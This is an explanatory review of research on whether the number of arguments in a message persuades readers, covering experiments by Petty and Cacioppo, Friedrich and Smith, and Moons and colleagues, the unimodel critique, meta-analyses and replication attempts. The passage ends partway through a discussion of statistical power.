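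The first explanation is that weak arguments change how readers see the strong ones. A student who has just read that higher fees would pay for shrubs on campus might become suspicious of the whole case and think less of the argument about library books. If so, the order of the arguments should matter. The second explanation is that weak arguments count against the proposal by themselves. The student would think as highly of the library argument as before, but would support the proposal less because of the argument about shrubs.

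The results favoured the second explanation. In the first experiment, Friedrich and Smith did not find the order effect that the first explanation predicts, and order did not affect readers' ratings of the arguments either. People who read only weak arguments rejected positions they had previously held, as they would if such arguments count against a case. Rating each argument might have made people unusually alert to quality, so the second experiment left out the ratings, and the pattern of results was the same. Weak arguments also still reduced the effect of strong ones when the researchers changed parts of the design likely to affect how people update their beliefs.

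This helps explain how careful readers treat weak arguments, which the tuition experiment left open. If weak arguments can turn people against a position, careful readers probably count them against the proposal instead of ignoring them or giving them a little credit.

In the illustrative formula from the first section, adding weak arguments can lower the score even when the reader is only moderately attentive (e = 0.5). With the same invented values, three strong arguments score 1.95 for this reader, and adding three weak ones lowers the score to 0.90. For a reader who barely thinks about the arguments, as in the tuition example, the same addition raises the score. An experiment with moderately attentive readers could therefore find that adding weak arguments reduces persuasion, even if less attentive readers would have found the longer list more persuasive.

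Friedrich and Smith's summary of the 1996 finding does not give separate results for involved and uninvolved readers. The finding is evidence that adding weak arguments can make a message less persuasive, which the model predicts for people who think carefully about the arguments. It does not show whether the longer list would have persuaded uninvolved readers more, as the number-of-arguments cue implies.

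### Repeating the same argument

Repetition lengthens a message without adding a reason, but it can still increase agreement. *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) reports three experiments on how this works. The experiments build on the illusion of truth, the tendency to rate a statement as truer when one has seen it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated this effect in 1977. They had people judge statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals," and a week later judge a mixture of old and new ones. People rated the old statements as truer, including those that were false. A common explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to process and mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

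Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether repetition makes weak arguments more persuasive. Moons and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Cacioppo and Petty in which agreement with weak arguments fell after repetition, and a 2001 experiment by Garcia-Marques and Mackie in which repetition helped weak messages. Moons and colleagues expected the result to depend on how carefully people process the arguments.

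In the first experiment, 39 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read arguments for a compulsory exam. The researchers told half the students that their own university was considering the exam, and told the others that Miami University was considering it, which would not affect them. Each student saw either four strong or four weak arguments, for six seconds apiece, among other arguments on the topic. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with those four arguments and with four new ones of the same quality.

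Students with nothing at stake agreed more with arguments they had already seen (4.57) than with new ones (3.78), and the increase was similar for strong and weak arguments. Students who might have to take the exam also agreed more with strong arguments they had already seen (5.17) than with new ones (4.32), but repetition did not significantly change their agreement with weak ones (3.20 and 3.34).

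The low-stakes students still distinguished between strong and weak arguments. They rated strong arguments at 5.01 and weak ones at 3.34, a gap of 1.67 points, compared with 1.47 among the high-stakes students. Repetition therefore worked on readers who could tell good arguments from bad ones, at least when the researchers asked them to judge each argument separately. In the 1984 exam experiment, by contrast, students rated the exam itself, which they could do without judging any of the arguments.

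In the second experiment, 52 students each saw both strong and weak arguments. The results were similar, although the interaction between quality and repetition among high-stakes students was only marginally significant (p = .07). Moons and colleagues also adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research, to analyze the answers. They used it to estimate how much agreement came from evaluating an argument and how much from familiarity.

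The method assumes that a student who evaluates an argument's content will accept a strong argument and reject a weak one. C is the probability that this evaluation decides the answer. When it does not, the student may still agree because the argument feels familiar, with probability F. This gives two equations:

P(agree with a strong argument) = C + F × (1 − C)

P(agree with a weak argument) = F × (1 − C)

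Subtracting the second from the first leaves C. If a student agrees with 70% of the strong arguments and 40% of the weak ones, C is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and F is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57.

On average, C was 0.16 for low-stakes students and 0.32 for high-stakes students. F was 0.56 for new arguments and 0.67 for repeated ones. Stakes had no significant effect on F, and repetition had no significant effect on C. Moons and colleagues conclude that familiarity increases agreement automatically, however carefully people process the arguments.

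F measures more than familiarity. It was already 0.56 for arguments that students had never seen, so it must include other reasons for agreeing, such as liking the idea of an exam. Only the increase of 0.11 is the effect of repetition. Moons and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with C, which will be low for a student who thinks hard but disagrees with the pretest readers about which arguments are strong.

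The estimates also do not fully explain why repetition failed to help weak arguments among high-stakes students. In the two equations, a rise in F increases agreement with strong and weak arguments equally. With C at 0.32, a rise of 0.11 in F should add about 7 percentage points to both. Repetition could help strong arguments more than weak ones only if it also increased C, and Moons and colleagues found no increase in C. Their evidence that careful readers resist repeated weak arguments therefore comes mainly from the ratings.

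In the third experiment, 83 students said whether they agreed with each of 60 arguments, then went through them again after a one-minute pause. The second time, some gave a fresh judgement, while others tried to remember their first answer. The researchers no longer had to rely on pretest readers, because they counted an argument as strong for a student who had first accepted it and weak for one who had first rejected it. Low-stakes students endorsed 28% of the arguments they had first rejected, and high-stakes students endorsed 17%. Both groups endorsed nearly 80% of those they had first accepted.

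If less attentive students had changed more of their answers by accident, they should also have abandoned more of the arguments they had first accepted, but they did not. The experiment still doesn't measure how much repetition contributed, because the second round contained no new arguments for comparison.

Repetition may also change how carefully people read. Moons and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Claypool and others in which people distinguished less between strong and weak messages after seeing an entire message of little personal relevance three times. This conflicts with the suggestion in Petty's slides that repetition increases thinking, but the effect may depend on how much is repeated. Moons and colleagues did not find it when they repeated single arguments once among other material, and they suggest that students then had less of an impression of seeing exactly the same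 thing again.

These effects of repetition don't depend on people counting arguments. Students in the first two experiments rated each argument separately, so repetition made individual arguments more convincing without adding to the case for the exam. Repetition could still affect experiments on the number of arguments. In work that Moons and colleagues cite, people rated a claim about the Statue of Liberty's arm as truer if they had already seen the phrase "Statue of Liberty." Nine arguments for the same exam are likely to share some words and ideas, so later ones may seem more convincing partly because they sound familiar.

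### Comparing the experiments

Wood and colleagues show that length can persuade some readers when the number of arguments is fixed. None of these experiments varied the number of arguments while keeping the word count the same, so they provide no equally direct evidence that the number of arguments can persuade on its own.

| Experiment | What varied | Who was affected | Whether quality mattered |
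|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | Words per argument, with three arguments in every message | Low-recall students; their difference from the others was not significant | It affected the opinions of high-recall students but not those of low-recall students |
| Chaiken | Six or two arguments | Involved students immediately after reading; their difference from uninvolved students was not significant | Not tested |
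| Friedrich and Smith | Strong and weak arguments, and their order | Readers in general, with no separate result by involvement | Yes; weak arguments reduced the effect of strong ones |
| Moons and colleagues, first two experiments | Whether students had already seen an argument | Low-stakes students for all arguments; high-stakes students for strong ones only | Yes, in both groups |

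## Other explanations of why more arguments persuade

Petty and Cacioppo concluded from their 1984 experiments that uninvolved students had used the number of arguments as a cue instead of weighing the arguments. Some critics deny that cues and arguments persuade people in different ways, and others object to how the experimenters defined a strong argument. Inattentive readers may also have good reason to trust a longer list, or a longer list may persuade them only because its author seems to be an expert.

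### Cues and arguments as evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson call their theory the unimodel because it has only one route to persuasion. In this theory, people reach a conclusion by combining a piece of information with a general belief that makes it relevant. In one of their examples, Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that the use of freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and ought to be prohibited. One reader agrees because she believes anything that thins the ozone layer should be prohibited. Another has no such belief but thinks experts are right, so he agrees because Smith is an expert. In the elaboration likelihood model, the first reader takes the central route and the second takes the peripheral route, but Kruglanski and Thompson see the same if-then reasoning in both.

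The number of arguments can serve as evidence in the same way. In the slides *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, Kruglanski (2020) writes peripheral cues as syllogisms and uses numerous arguments as an example. A student reading a proposal for higher fees might believe that proposals with many arguments are usually good, notice that this one has many, and conclude that it is probably good.

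Kruglanski and Thompson argue that earlier experiments found a difference between cues and arguments because the cues were short and easy and the arguments were long and hard. They judged the cue easier to process in all thirteen of the prominent studies they examined from the two research traditions. In most, the cue also came first. An uninvolved reader who took in only the easy information would therefore have taken in the cue.

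The 1984 exam experiment is one of the thirteen, but this criticism only partly fits it. The number of arguments was not a separate passage with its own length, and students learned it while reading the arguments, not beforehand. But noticing that there were many reasons was still easier than judging them, so the unimodel predicts the same result as Petty and Cacioppo's theory.

To distinguish between the theories, Kruglanski and Thompson report three experiments that made a cue harder to process. Students at the University of Maryland read about a proposed exam for final-year students and a description of a supporter, Mr Whittaker. Some read that he had worked on university curricula, which made him an expert, and others that he had worked on physical education for young children. All the students then read the same letter from him, with four moderately weak arguments and two strong ones,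 and rated the exam from −4 to 4. The last column shows how much higher they rated it when Whittaker was an expert.

| Experiment | Description of Whittaker | Students | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One page | Uninvolved | −0.53 |
| First | One page | Involved | +1.17 |
| Second | One page | Involved | +1.45 |
| Second | One page | Involved but distracted | −0.74 |
| Third | Two sentences | Involved | +1.09 |
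| Third | Two sentences | Involved but distracted | +1.86 |
| Third | One page | Involved | +1.86 |
| Third | One page | Involved but distracted | −1.08 |

The distracted students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. With the one-page description, expertise increased support for the exam only among students who had both the motivation and the ability to read it properly, as argument quality had in earlier research. With the two-sentence description, expertise increased support among distracted students too. The unimodel doesn't explain all the results in the table, however. Under the unimodel, expertise in the long description should have made no difference to uninvolved or distracted students, but in all three experiments they favoured the exam less when Whittaker was an expert, and in the third the difference was more than a point.

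In a fourth experiment, short opening arguments worked like cues. Its 174 students read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones. Among uninvolved students, strong opening arguments raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.20, while the quality of the longer arguments made almost no difference (1.51 and 1.59). Among involved students, the quality of the opening arguments made little difference (1.12 and 1.32), but strong longer arguments raised the rating from 0.33 to 1.94. Everyone read eight arguments, so the experiment did not test the effect of number. But it suggests that uninvolved readers can respond to argument quality when the arguments are short and come first. The finding that quality did not affect uninvolved students in 1984 may therefore depend on how much work it took to judge those arguments.

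Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model can accept much of this. Petty and Cacioppo wrote in 1986 that persuasion by the peripheral route may involve fairly complex reasoning, as long as people do not examine the arguments themselves. Reading a page about someone's career can therefore take effort without counting as elaboration. Their third postulate also allows one feature of a message to work in several ways. A long account of an expert's work might make involved students think more favourably about the exam, which would be an effect on elaboration rather than a cue effect.

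Kruglanski and Thompson checked this possibility by sorting the thoughts students listed. Thoughts about the exam in general, together with new arguments the students came up with, explained the effect of the long description, but thoughts about the arguments in the letter did not. They do not count this as central processing, because earlier researchers had defined that by thoughts about the arguments in the message. The definition seems too narrow, because a student who thinks of a new argument for the exam is considering the exam's merits. A defender can therefore reasonably treat the result as elaboration biased by the expert's reputation.

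The remaining disagreement is about what happens after people are persuaded. Petty and Briñol maintain that people can be persuaded with a lot of thinking or very little, but that the processes and consequences differ. Kruglanski and Thompson agree that careful thinking makes attitudes last longer, but they expect this whether people think about arguments or about a cue. They point out that a 1985 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker paired strong arguments with a prestigious source and weak arguments with a less prestigious one. The difference in the two messages' effects on attitudes lasted 10 to 14 days among involved students but not among uninvolved ones. Since the arguments and the source varied together, the result does not show which produced the lasting attitudes.

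A better test would make the number of arguments hard to work out. Students could read a few short arguments in favor of an exam, then a long meeting record from which they could work out how many more reasons the speakers gave. The unimodel predicts that the number of reasons would influence involved students more than uninvolved ones, and that the effect would last if students had thought carefully about the number. If the number works only as a peripheral cue, involved students should rely on the arguments instead, and any effect of the number should fade sooner.

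### Whether the definition of a strong argument is circular

The 1984 experiments also depend on the distinction between strong and weak arguments. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected in 1990 that the researchers' way of choosing the arguments makes one of the model's predictions true by definition. The model predicts that strong arguments persuade careful readers more than weak ones do, but the researchers define an argument as strong if careful readers think about it favourably.

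If an experiment found no difference between strong and weak arguments, its authors could keep the prediction by deciding that the arguments had not really differed in strength, or that readers had not thought carefully enough. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* quotes O'Keefe comparing the model's finding to "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried," which is true by definition.

The comparison is slightly overstated. The pretest measures one group's thoughts and the experiment measures another group's attitudes, so their results could conflict. The definition also doesn't specify how people respond when they aren't thinking carefully. It does not imply that nine weak arguments will persuade uninvolved readers more than three, so the central claim about the number of arguments is not circular. A defender could still dismiss a result that contradicts this claim by saying that the supposedly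 uninvolved readers had thought about the message.

One reply is to judge the arguments without asking whether they persuade anyone. For *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, used a list of questions from argumentation theory to assess Petty and Cacioppo's eighteen arguments for the exam. One strong argument was that average grades had risen by 31% at Duke University since it introduced such exams, but by only 8% at comparable universities without them. The judges asked, among other things, whether anything else could plausibly explain the rise.

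The answers were favourable 89.7% of the time for the nine strong arguments and 71.4% for the nine weak ones. They were unfavourable 3.1% of the time for the strong arguments and 25.3% for the weak ones, and the rest were neutral. The strong arguments were therefore better by a standard that does not refer to readers' thoughts.

Experimenters could use the same standard to choose new arguments before testing the cue. If nine arguments that do badly on the questions still persuade uninvolved readers more than three such arguments do, the effect does not depend on the thought-listing definition. If they don't, the 1984 result may be partly due to the particular arguments chosen through the pretest.

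### Desirable consequences and likely consequences

In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (1988), Areni and Lutz examined how the strong and weak arguments differ. They separated how likely the claimed consequence is, which they call argument strength, from how desirable it is, which they call argument valence.

Areni and Lutz had people judge how desirable and how likely the consequences in Petty and Cacioppo's arguments seemed. The strong and weak arguments differed in desirability but not in likelihood. The strong arguments for the exam included higher starting salaries for graduates, while the weak ones included more support from parents and more anxiety among students.

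The two judges disagreed in part. They found more faults with the weak arguments than with the strong ones, both on questions about likelihood (14.6% and 3.0% of all answers) and on questions about desirability (10.7% and none). *A Normative And Empirical Approach* concludes that the weak arguments had both kinds of flaw, but Areni and Lutz's participants noticed only one. Areni and Lutz had suggested that people need more motivation and ability to see that a consequence is unlikely than to see that it is undesirable.

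This narrows the claim that more arguments persuade uninvolved readers whether or not the arguments are strong. If the students in 1984 saw the arguments as Areni and Lutz's participants did, they thought the weak ones described consequences that were believable but not worth much. The exam experiment would then show that a longer list of unattractive consequences can sway uninvolved students, but not how they respond to attractive promises backed by poor evidence.

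The finding partly strengthens the case for the cue, because students who missed a difference as obvious as the one between higher salaries and more anxiety had probably given the arguments very little thought. But the involved students may have thought less carefully than the model suggests, because they could reject the weak arguments by noticing that they did not want the results the exam would bring. A list of desirable but doubtful claims might also persuade fairly careful readers because of what it promises, rather than how many claims it makes.

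Later researchers have varied the two kinds of quality separately. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* describes materials for a Dutch experiment that kept the consequences the same and changed only the support for them. In one argument, average grades rose by 34% after a university introduced an oral exam. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which could explain the rise. Hustinx and colleagues varied likelihood, desirability and involvement in one experiment, and found that texts were more persuasive when their arguments described more desirable consequences.

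An experiment on the cue could vary whether the consequences described in the arguments are likely or unlikely, and desirable or undesirable, and give uninvolved readers either three or nine arguments of each kind. If these readers use only the number of arguments, six more should increase their agreement by about the same amount for all four kinds. If agreement increases only when the consequences are desirable, the readers are responding to that desirability, possibly without considering how likely the consequences are.

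### When counting is reasonable

A reader who judges a conclusion by the number of arguments for it may not be making a mistake. In the unimodel, information counts as evidence if the reader believes it makes the conclusion more probable, and a large number of arguments could meet that condition. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much the number of arguments should matter.

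Suppose that a reader starts out thinking that a proposal is half as likely to be good as bad. The odds that it is good are then 1 to 2, or about 33%. Each argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which means that the reader is 1.2 times as likely to come across it if the proposal is good as if it is bad. If the arguments are independent, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.2 for each one:

odds after n arguments = 0.5 × 1.2ⁿ

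Three arguments give odds of 0.5 × 1.728 = 0.864, and the probability is 0.864 ÷ 1.864, or about 46%. Nine give odds of about 2.58 and a probability of about 72%. Each argument is only slight evidence, but six more change the reader's estimate of the proposal from probably bad to probably good. The reader can make this inference without studying any of the arguments, given a sound idea of how strong the evidence from one argument usually is.

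The calculation depends heavily on whether the arguments are independent. If the nine arguments restate three points, the last six add nothing and the probability stays at 46%. If each of those six has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the probability rises only to about 54%. The arguments that an exam will raise grades and that it will make students work harder may be largely the same reason. If so, readers who count both in full will become too confident.

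An advocate who can always add reasons is a bigger problem. If a university official could find nine arguments for any proposal, good or bad, the reader learns nothing from seeing nine, and the probability that the proposal is good remains at 33%. In a less extreme case, where advocates find nine arguments for 90% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio for the whole list is 1.5 and the probability rises to about 43%.

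| What the reader sees | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the proposal is good |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 1 | 33% |
| Three independent arguments | 1.73 | 46% |
| Nine independent arguments | 5.16 | 72% |
| Nine arguments that restate three points | 1.73 | 46% |
| Nine arguments from someone who finds nine for 90% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones | 1.5 | 43% |
| Nine arguments from someone who could find nine for any proposal | 1 | 33% |

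Even when the length of a list is uninformative, its content can be informative. Advocates normally use the best reasons available, so a careful reader who finds those reasons poor may conclude that no better ones exist. If each poor argument had a likelihood ratio of 0.9, three would lower the probability from 33% to about 27%, and nine would lower it to about 16%. Petty and Cacioppo found the same pattern among involved students.

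This is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model, because a peripheral cue can be a sensible way to save effort. But the calculation is a reason not to call everyone who relies on the number of arguments careless, especially when a reader lacks the knowledge to judge the arguments and has no reason to suspect the author.

The two accounts lead to different predictions when readers know that the number of arguments is uninformative. An experimenter could tell students, in one prominent sentence, that a computer had decided at random whether to show them three or nine arguments from the same larger set. Readers who use the number as evidence should then stop giving nine arguments extra credit for their number. If students remember the sentence but nine weak arguments still persuade them more than three do, they are relying on a habit that persists even when they know the number is uninformative.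 The experimenter would need to check that students remember the sentence, because uninvolved readers might overlook it.

### Judging the author by the list

A long list of arguments may persuade readers because they trust its author. People see someone who gives more arguments as more expert, according to the abstract of *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*. Kruglanski and Thompson also suggested that convincing arguments could make an author seem more expert, just as an author's expertise can make arguments seem more convincing. In their third experiment, two sentences about Whittaker's expertise were enough to influence distracted students, which suggests that apparent expertise can increase agreement.

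The same abstract reports that more arguments also make a source seem more intent on persuading, which could reduce agreement. As an invented example, suppose that six extra arguments raise perceived expertise by 0.6 points and perceived intent by 0.5, and that each point of expertise adds 0.5 to agreement while each point of intent subtracts 0.3. The net effect is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15. If the longer list raised agreement by 1 point in total, these two impressions of the source would explain only 0.15 points of the increase. Higher expertise ratings are therefore not enough to show that perceived expertise explains why more arguments persuade.

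It is also unclear whether high ratings of the author lead to agreement or result from it. A student who already agrees with the message may decide that its author must know the subject. In Wood and colleagues' experiment on message length, the students whom long messages persuaded most rated the speaker's expertise almost the same after long and short messages. This is evidence against the explanation that long messages persuade by making the speaker seem more expert, at least among those students.

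Defenders of the model can treat the author's apparent expertise as another peripheral cue. But if apparent expertise explains the whole effect, the number of arguments should no longer influence readers who already know how expert the author is.

Experimenters could test this by describing the author's expertise in two sentences before the message, since even distracted students seem able to absorb that much. Half the uninvolved students would read that the author was a leading specialist, and the other half that he had no relevant training. Within each group, some students would then read three weak arguments and the rest would read nine. If students use the number itself, nine arguments should persuade them more than three, whichever author they read about. If they use the number to judge the author's expertise, the difference should shrink in both groups and disappear among students who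 fully believe the description.

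## Meta-analyses, replications and statistical power

All of these explanations assume that a longer list of arguments persuades uninvolved readers. The main evidence is one experiment with 168 students, published more than forty years ago. Researchers have since tested other parts of the elaboration likelihood model with thousands of people, but they have rarely retested the effect of the number of arguments.

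### The search for a direct replication

No one appears to have published a preregistered replication of the comparison between three and nine arguments. In a preregistered study, researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, so they can't later choose whichever analysis gives the result they expected.

Such a replication may be coming. Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments* describes a project by Jos Hornikx and Hans Hoeken that runs from June 2026 to June 2029. It concerns the advice to use strong arguments with a motivated audience and many arguments, whatever their quality, with a less motivated one. This advice matches the findings of Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiment. Hornikx and Hoeken plan two exact and two approximate replications of the classic study behind the advice, and will combine the results in a meta-analysis. According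 to the project description, researchers have rarely replicated the study.

The closest published attempt is Pentony's 1987 study of students voting on their own exam questions, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*. Pentony found no significant effect of the number of arguments and no interaction with involvement. But Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, left the study out of their meta-analysis because Pentony varied involvement only after the students had received the message. Involvement therefore could not have affected how carefully they read the arguments, so the study is a poor test of whether it changes how people respond to the number of arguments.

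Pentony suggests that the null result may also have occurred because the exam question made all the students more diligent. In that case, few of them were the inattentive readers a cue should influence. Six more arguments of moderate quality would also have given careful readers little reason to agree more or less. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the number of arguments acting as a cue.

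Chaiken also found no significant effect of the number of arguments among uninvolved students in 1980. Johnson and Eagly point out that her involved students expected an interview and a discussion about the topic, which may have made them worry about the impression they would give. Petty and Cacioppo's involved students expected a policy to affect them. This difference makes the two involved groups hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the two uninvolved groups responded differently to longer lists.

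Researchers studying the number of arguments have recently focused mostly on other questions. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, argues that more arguments make a purchase feel less risky when people buy the product for its usefulness, but not when they buy it for pleasure. Pozharliev distinguishes this from a difference between high and low involvement. The abstract of *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* treats it as established that more arguments can make a message more persuasive.

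### Involvement and argument quality in Johnson and Eagly's meta-analysis

Almost nobody has repeated the main comparison, so most of the evidence is indirect. It concerns the assumptions behind the 1984 experiments that involved people respond more to argument quality and that uninvolved people respond more to cues. None of the meta-analyses or large replications below tests whether the number of arguments is one of those cues.

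Johnson and Eagly searched for studies of involvement up to July 1987 and included 38 in their meta-analysis. Some dealt with people's values and others with the impression people would make. The 20 relevant here varied whether an issue affected people's own outcomes, as Petty and Cacioppo did. The 1984 exam experiment was the only study in the meta-analysis that varied both the strength and number of arguments in a factorial design.

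For each study, they subtracted the average persuasion of uninvolved people from that of involved people and divided by the standard deviation. The result, d, is positive if involved people were more persuaded. For example, if attitudes on a nine-point scale had a standard deviation of 2, a d of 0.31 would mean a difference of about 0.6 points.

| Studies | Arguments | Number of effect sizes | Mean d | 95% interval |
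|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Strong | 18 | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| All | Weak | 17 | −0.26 | −0.39 to −0.14 |
| Ohio State researchers | Strong | 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.73 |
| Ohio State researchers | Weak | 11 | −0.58 | −0.76 to −0.39 |
| Other researchers | Strong | 9 | 0.14 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| Other researchers | Weak | 6 | 0.01 | −0.16 to 0.18 |

The analysis by research group includes one more effect size for strong arguments than the overall analysis.

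Overall, the results fit the model. Involvement made people more receptive to strong arguments and less receptive to weak ones. However, most of this pattern came from studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues, and one by Leippe and Elkin. Johnson and Eagly called this group the Ohio State researchers because Petty, Cacioppo and Leippe all earned their doctorates there. Moving Leippe and Elkin's study to the other group, or leaving it out, made essentially no difference.

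Petty and Cacioppo preferred to judge their theory by comparing strong and weak arguments at each level of involvement. Johnson and Eagly acknowledge that they instead compared levels of involvement for each kind of argument. Both comparisons give the same interaction, because the advantage of strong arguments among involved people minus their advantage among uninvolved people equals the d for strong arguments minus the d for weak ones. Using the averages in the table, the interaction is about 1.14 for the Ohio State researchers and 0.13 for the others. These figures are rough because not every study used both kinds of argument.

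To look for an explanation, Johnson and Eagly asked 182 students to rate the arguments from the studies. They found no sign that the Ohio State researchers had used a sharper contrast between strong and weak arguments. The Ohio State researchers might have been better at making students feel involved, but 40% of the studies had no suitable check on this. They might also have left weaker results unpublished, while researchers less committed to the theory were willing to report them. Johnson and Eagly could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

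*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University dissertation, provides some supporting evidence from two experiments in which strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among involved people. It proposes that involvement makes people read even-handedly only when they know little about the topic beforehand. If that is right, differences in what participants knew could explain some of the inconsistency.

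The gap between the research groups matters for the number-of-arguments cue because the 1984 experiments, which used involvement to produce careful and careless readers, came from the more successful group. If that manipulation has little effect elsewhere, other researchers could fail to find the cue because their "uninvolved" readers paid as much attention as the involved ones.

In the exam experiment, the difference between involved and uninvolved students who read nine weak arguments was so large that Johnson and Eagly treated it as one of four outliers in their meta-analysis. Without those four, the average for weak arguments shrank from −0.26 to −0.21. Johnson and Eagly suggest that the nine arguments worked as a cue for uninvolved students and gave involved students a lot of weak material to reject.

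Either of these influences could produce a large difference without the other. For example, uninvolved students might rate the exam at 5 after either three or nine weak arguments, while involved students drop from 4 to 2. The difference between the groups would grow from 1 point to 3, even though the number of arguments had no effect on the uninvolved students. The outlier is therefore not separate evidence for the cue.

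Johnson and Eagly examined message length in place of the number of arguments because more studies reported it. If longer messages are more persuasive to uninvolved people, the effect of involvement on persuasion (d) should become more negative for weak arguments as messages get longer. Length did not predict this effect, either alone or in combination with argument strength. This is limited evidence against a strong length cue, because the studies differed in many other ways and a long message can contain few arguments.

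The meta-analysis also covers a narrow set of topics. Sixteen of the 20 studies used university issues, and 11 of those used the compulsory exam. Even the well-supported finding that involved people respond more to strong arguments may partly reflect how students react to that one proposal.

### Whether people use cues and arguments together

In 1986 the communication researcher James Stiff published a meta-analysis of studies on supporting information, such as evidence for a claim. He favoured a capacity model of attention over the elaboration likelihood model. In a capacity model, people have limited attention, but they can divide it between tasks and find more of it when something matters to them. A reader could therefore weigh the evidence in a message and also consider who wrote it.

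Petty and colleagues replied in 1987 that their model already allows people to weigh arguments and also use cues such as their number. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the theory, but it affects what an experiment on the number of arguments can show. A reader who weighs nine weak arguments may also be slightly swayed by how many there are. If rejecting the arguments lowers her rating by 1.5 points and their number raises it by 0.5, an experimenter will see a drop of 1 point and may conclude that she ignored the number.

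Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis tested a different part of the model, the prediction that argument quality matters more when people think carefully. The combined results supported this prediction, which is an important part of the case for two routes to persuasion. But the prediction could be true even if careless readers don't count arguments.

### Many Labs 3 and the dispute over its procedure

Large replications have also focused on argument quality. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton et al., 2016) repeated a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris on need for cognition, which is how much people tend to engage in and enjoy thinking. The original experiment found that argument quality influenced people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low one.

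*Many Labs 3* included this among ten known effects it used to examine whether experimental results change over the academic semester. It recruited 2,696 people from 20 university participant pools, plus 737 online. The persuasion study had 2,365 participants in the laboratory, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

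Strong arguments persuaded these participants more than weak ones did (F(1, 2361) = 79.9). The effect explained about 3.3% of the variation after allowing for the other factors, equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.37 standard deviations. But the difference did not reliably depend on need for cognition, so FORRT classifies the outcome as mixed. The null result for need for cognition was not due to the arguments being too similar in quality, because participants could tell the strong ones from the weak ones.

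Petty and Cacioppo objected that features of the Many Labs 3 procedure could have hidden the interaction. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these objections in 2017 by comparing that procedure with a revised one. They found the predicted interaction only with the revised procedure.

In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. Using the revised procedure, they also found the interaction (p < .001), but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated. The effect size was f² = 0.025, meaning that the interaction explained 2.5% as much variation as the statistical model left unexplained. The 95% interval ran from 0.006 to 0.056 and excluded the earlier estimate.

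The new data did not confirm that the revised procedure was better than the original (p = .135), so it is still unclear why Many Labs 3 found no interaction. The changes may have helped too little to detect even with 1,219 people, or they may have made no difference. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples, for future work.

This exchange supports a modest version of the claim that people who like to think respond more to argument quality. It also shows how far an effect can shrink when other laboratories measure it with more people. However, the exchange concerns need for cognition, which is a lasting trait, rather than involvement, which depends on the topic. Nor does it show that anyone used the number of arguments as a cue, since every participant could have responded to quality as predicted without doing so.

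### Repeating the study of endorsers

A 1983 advertising experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, comes closer to testing how people use cues. Students saw a magazine advertisement for a disposable razor that gave strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary people. Argument quality influenced the students' attitudes more when they were involved, while the endorsers had more effect when the students were not involved.

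Kerr and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2015 and did not reproduce its main pattern. The failure is hard to interpret because celebrities and advertisements change in meaning over three decades. An endorser who impressed students in 1983 may need replacing, and the replacement may impress students less. This problem is smaller for experiments that compare three arguments with nine about a compulsory exam, because the difference in number does not change over time.

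People can recognise a celebrity endorser in a photograph without reading the text, but they have to look at the message to see that it contains many reasons. A successful replication with endorsers would therefore show that uninvolved people use some cues, but not whether they use the number of arguments. Likewise, the failed replication weakens the general case for peripheral cues without contradicting the 1984 result.

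### The power of the 1984 exam experiment

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if there is a real effect of a particular size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two equal groups of n people, and the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the smallest difference that an experiment can detect with 80% power is approximately:

smallest difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

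If the exam experiment's eight groups were equal, each had 21 students. Combining the strong-argument and weak-argument groups then gives 42 uninvolved students who read nine arguments and 42 who read three. The smallest detectable difference between them is 2.80 × √(2/42), or about 0.61 standard deviations. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, from the significance threshold, and 0.84, from the requirement of 80% power.

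That is a large effect for a change in the number of arguments. In Many Labs 3, strong arguments were only about 0.37 standard deviations more persuasive than weak ones.

The theory also predicts that the number of arguments affects uninvolved students more than involved ones. To test this, the experimenter has to compare the two effects directly, because one can be significant and the other non-significant even when they hardly differ. Each effect is a difference between two groups of 42, so subtracting one from the other doubles the variance, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 2.80 × √(4/42), or about 0.86.

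The comparison between nine and three weak arguments among uninvolved students has only 21 students in each group, so its smallest detectable difference is also about 0.86. The table shows the power for a range of true effects. Its last column applies to both this comparison and the interaction between the number of arguments and involvement.

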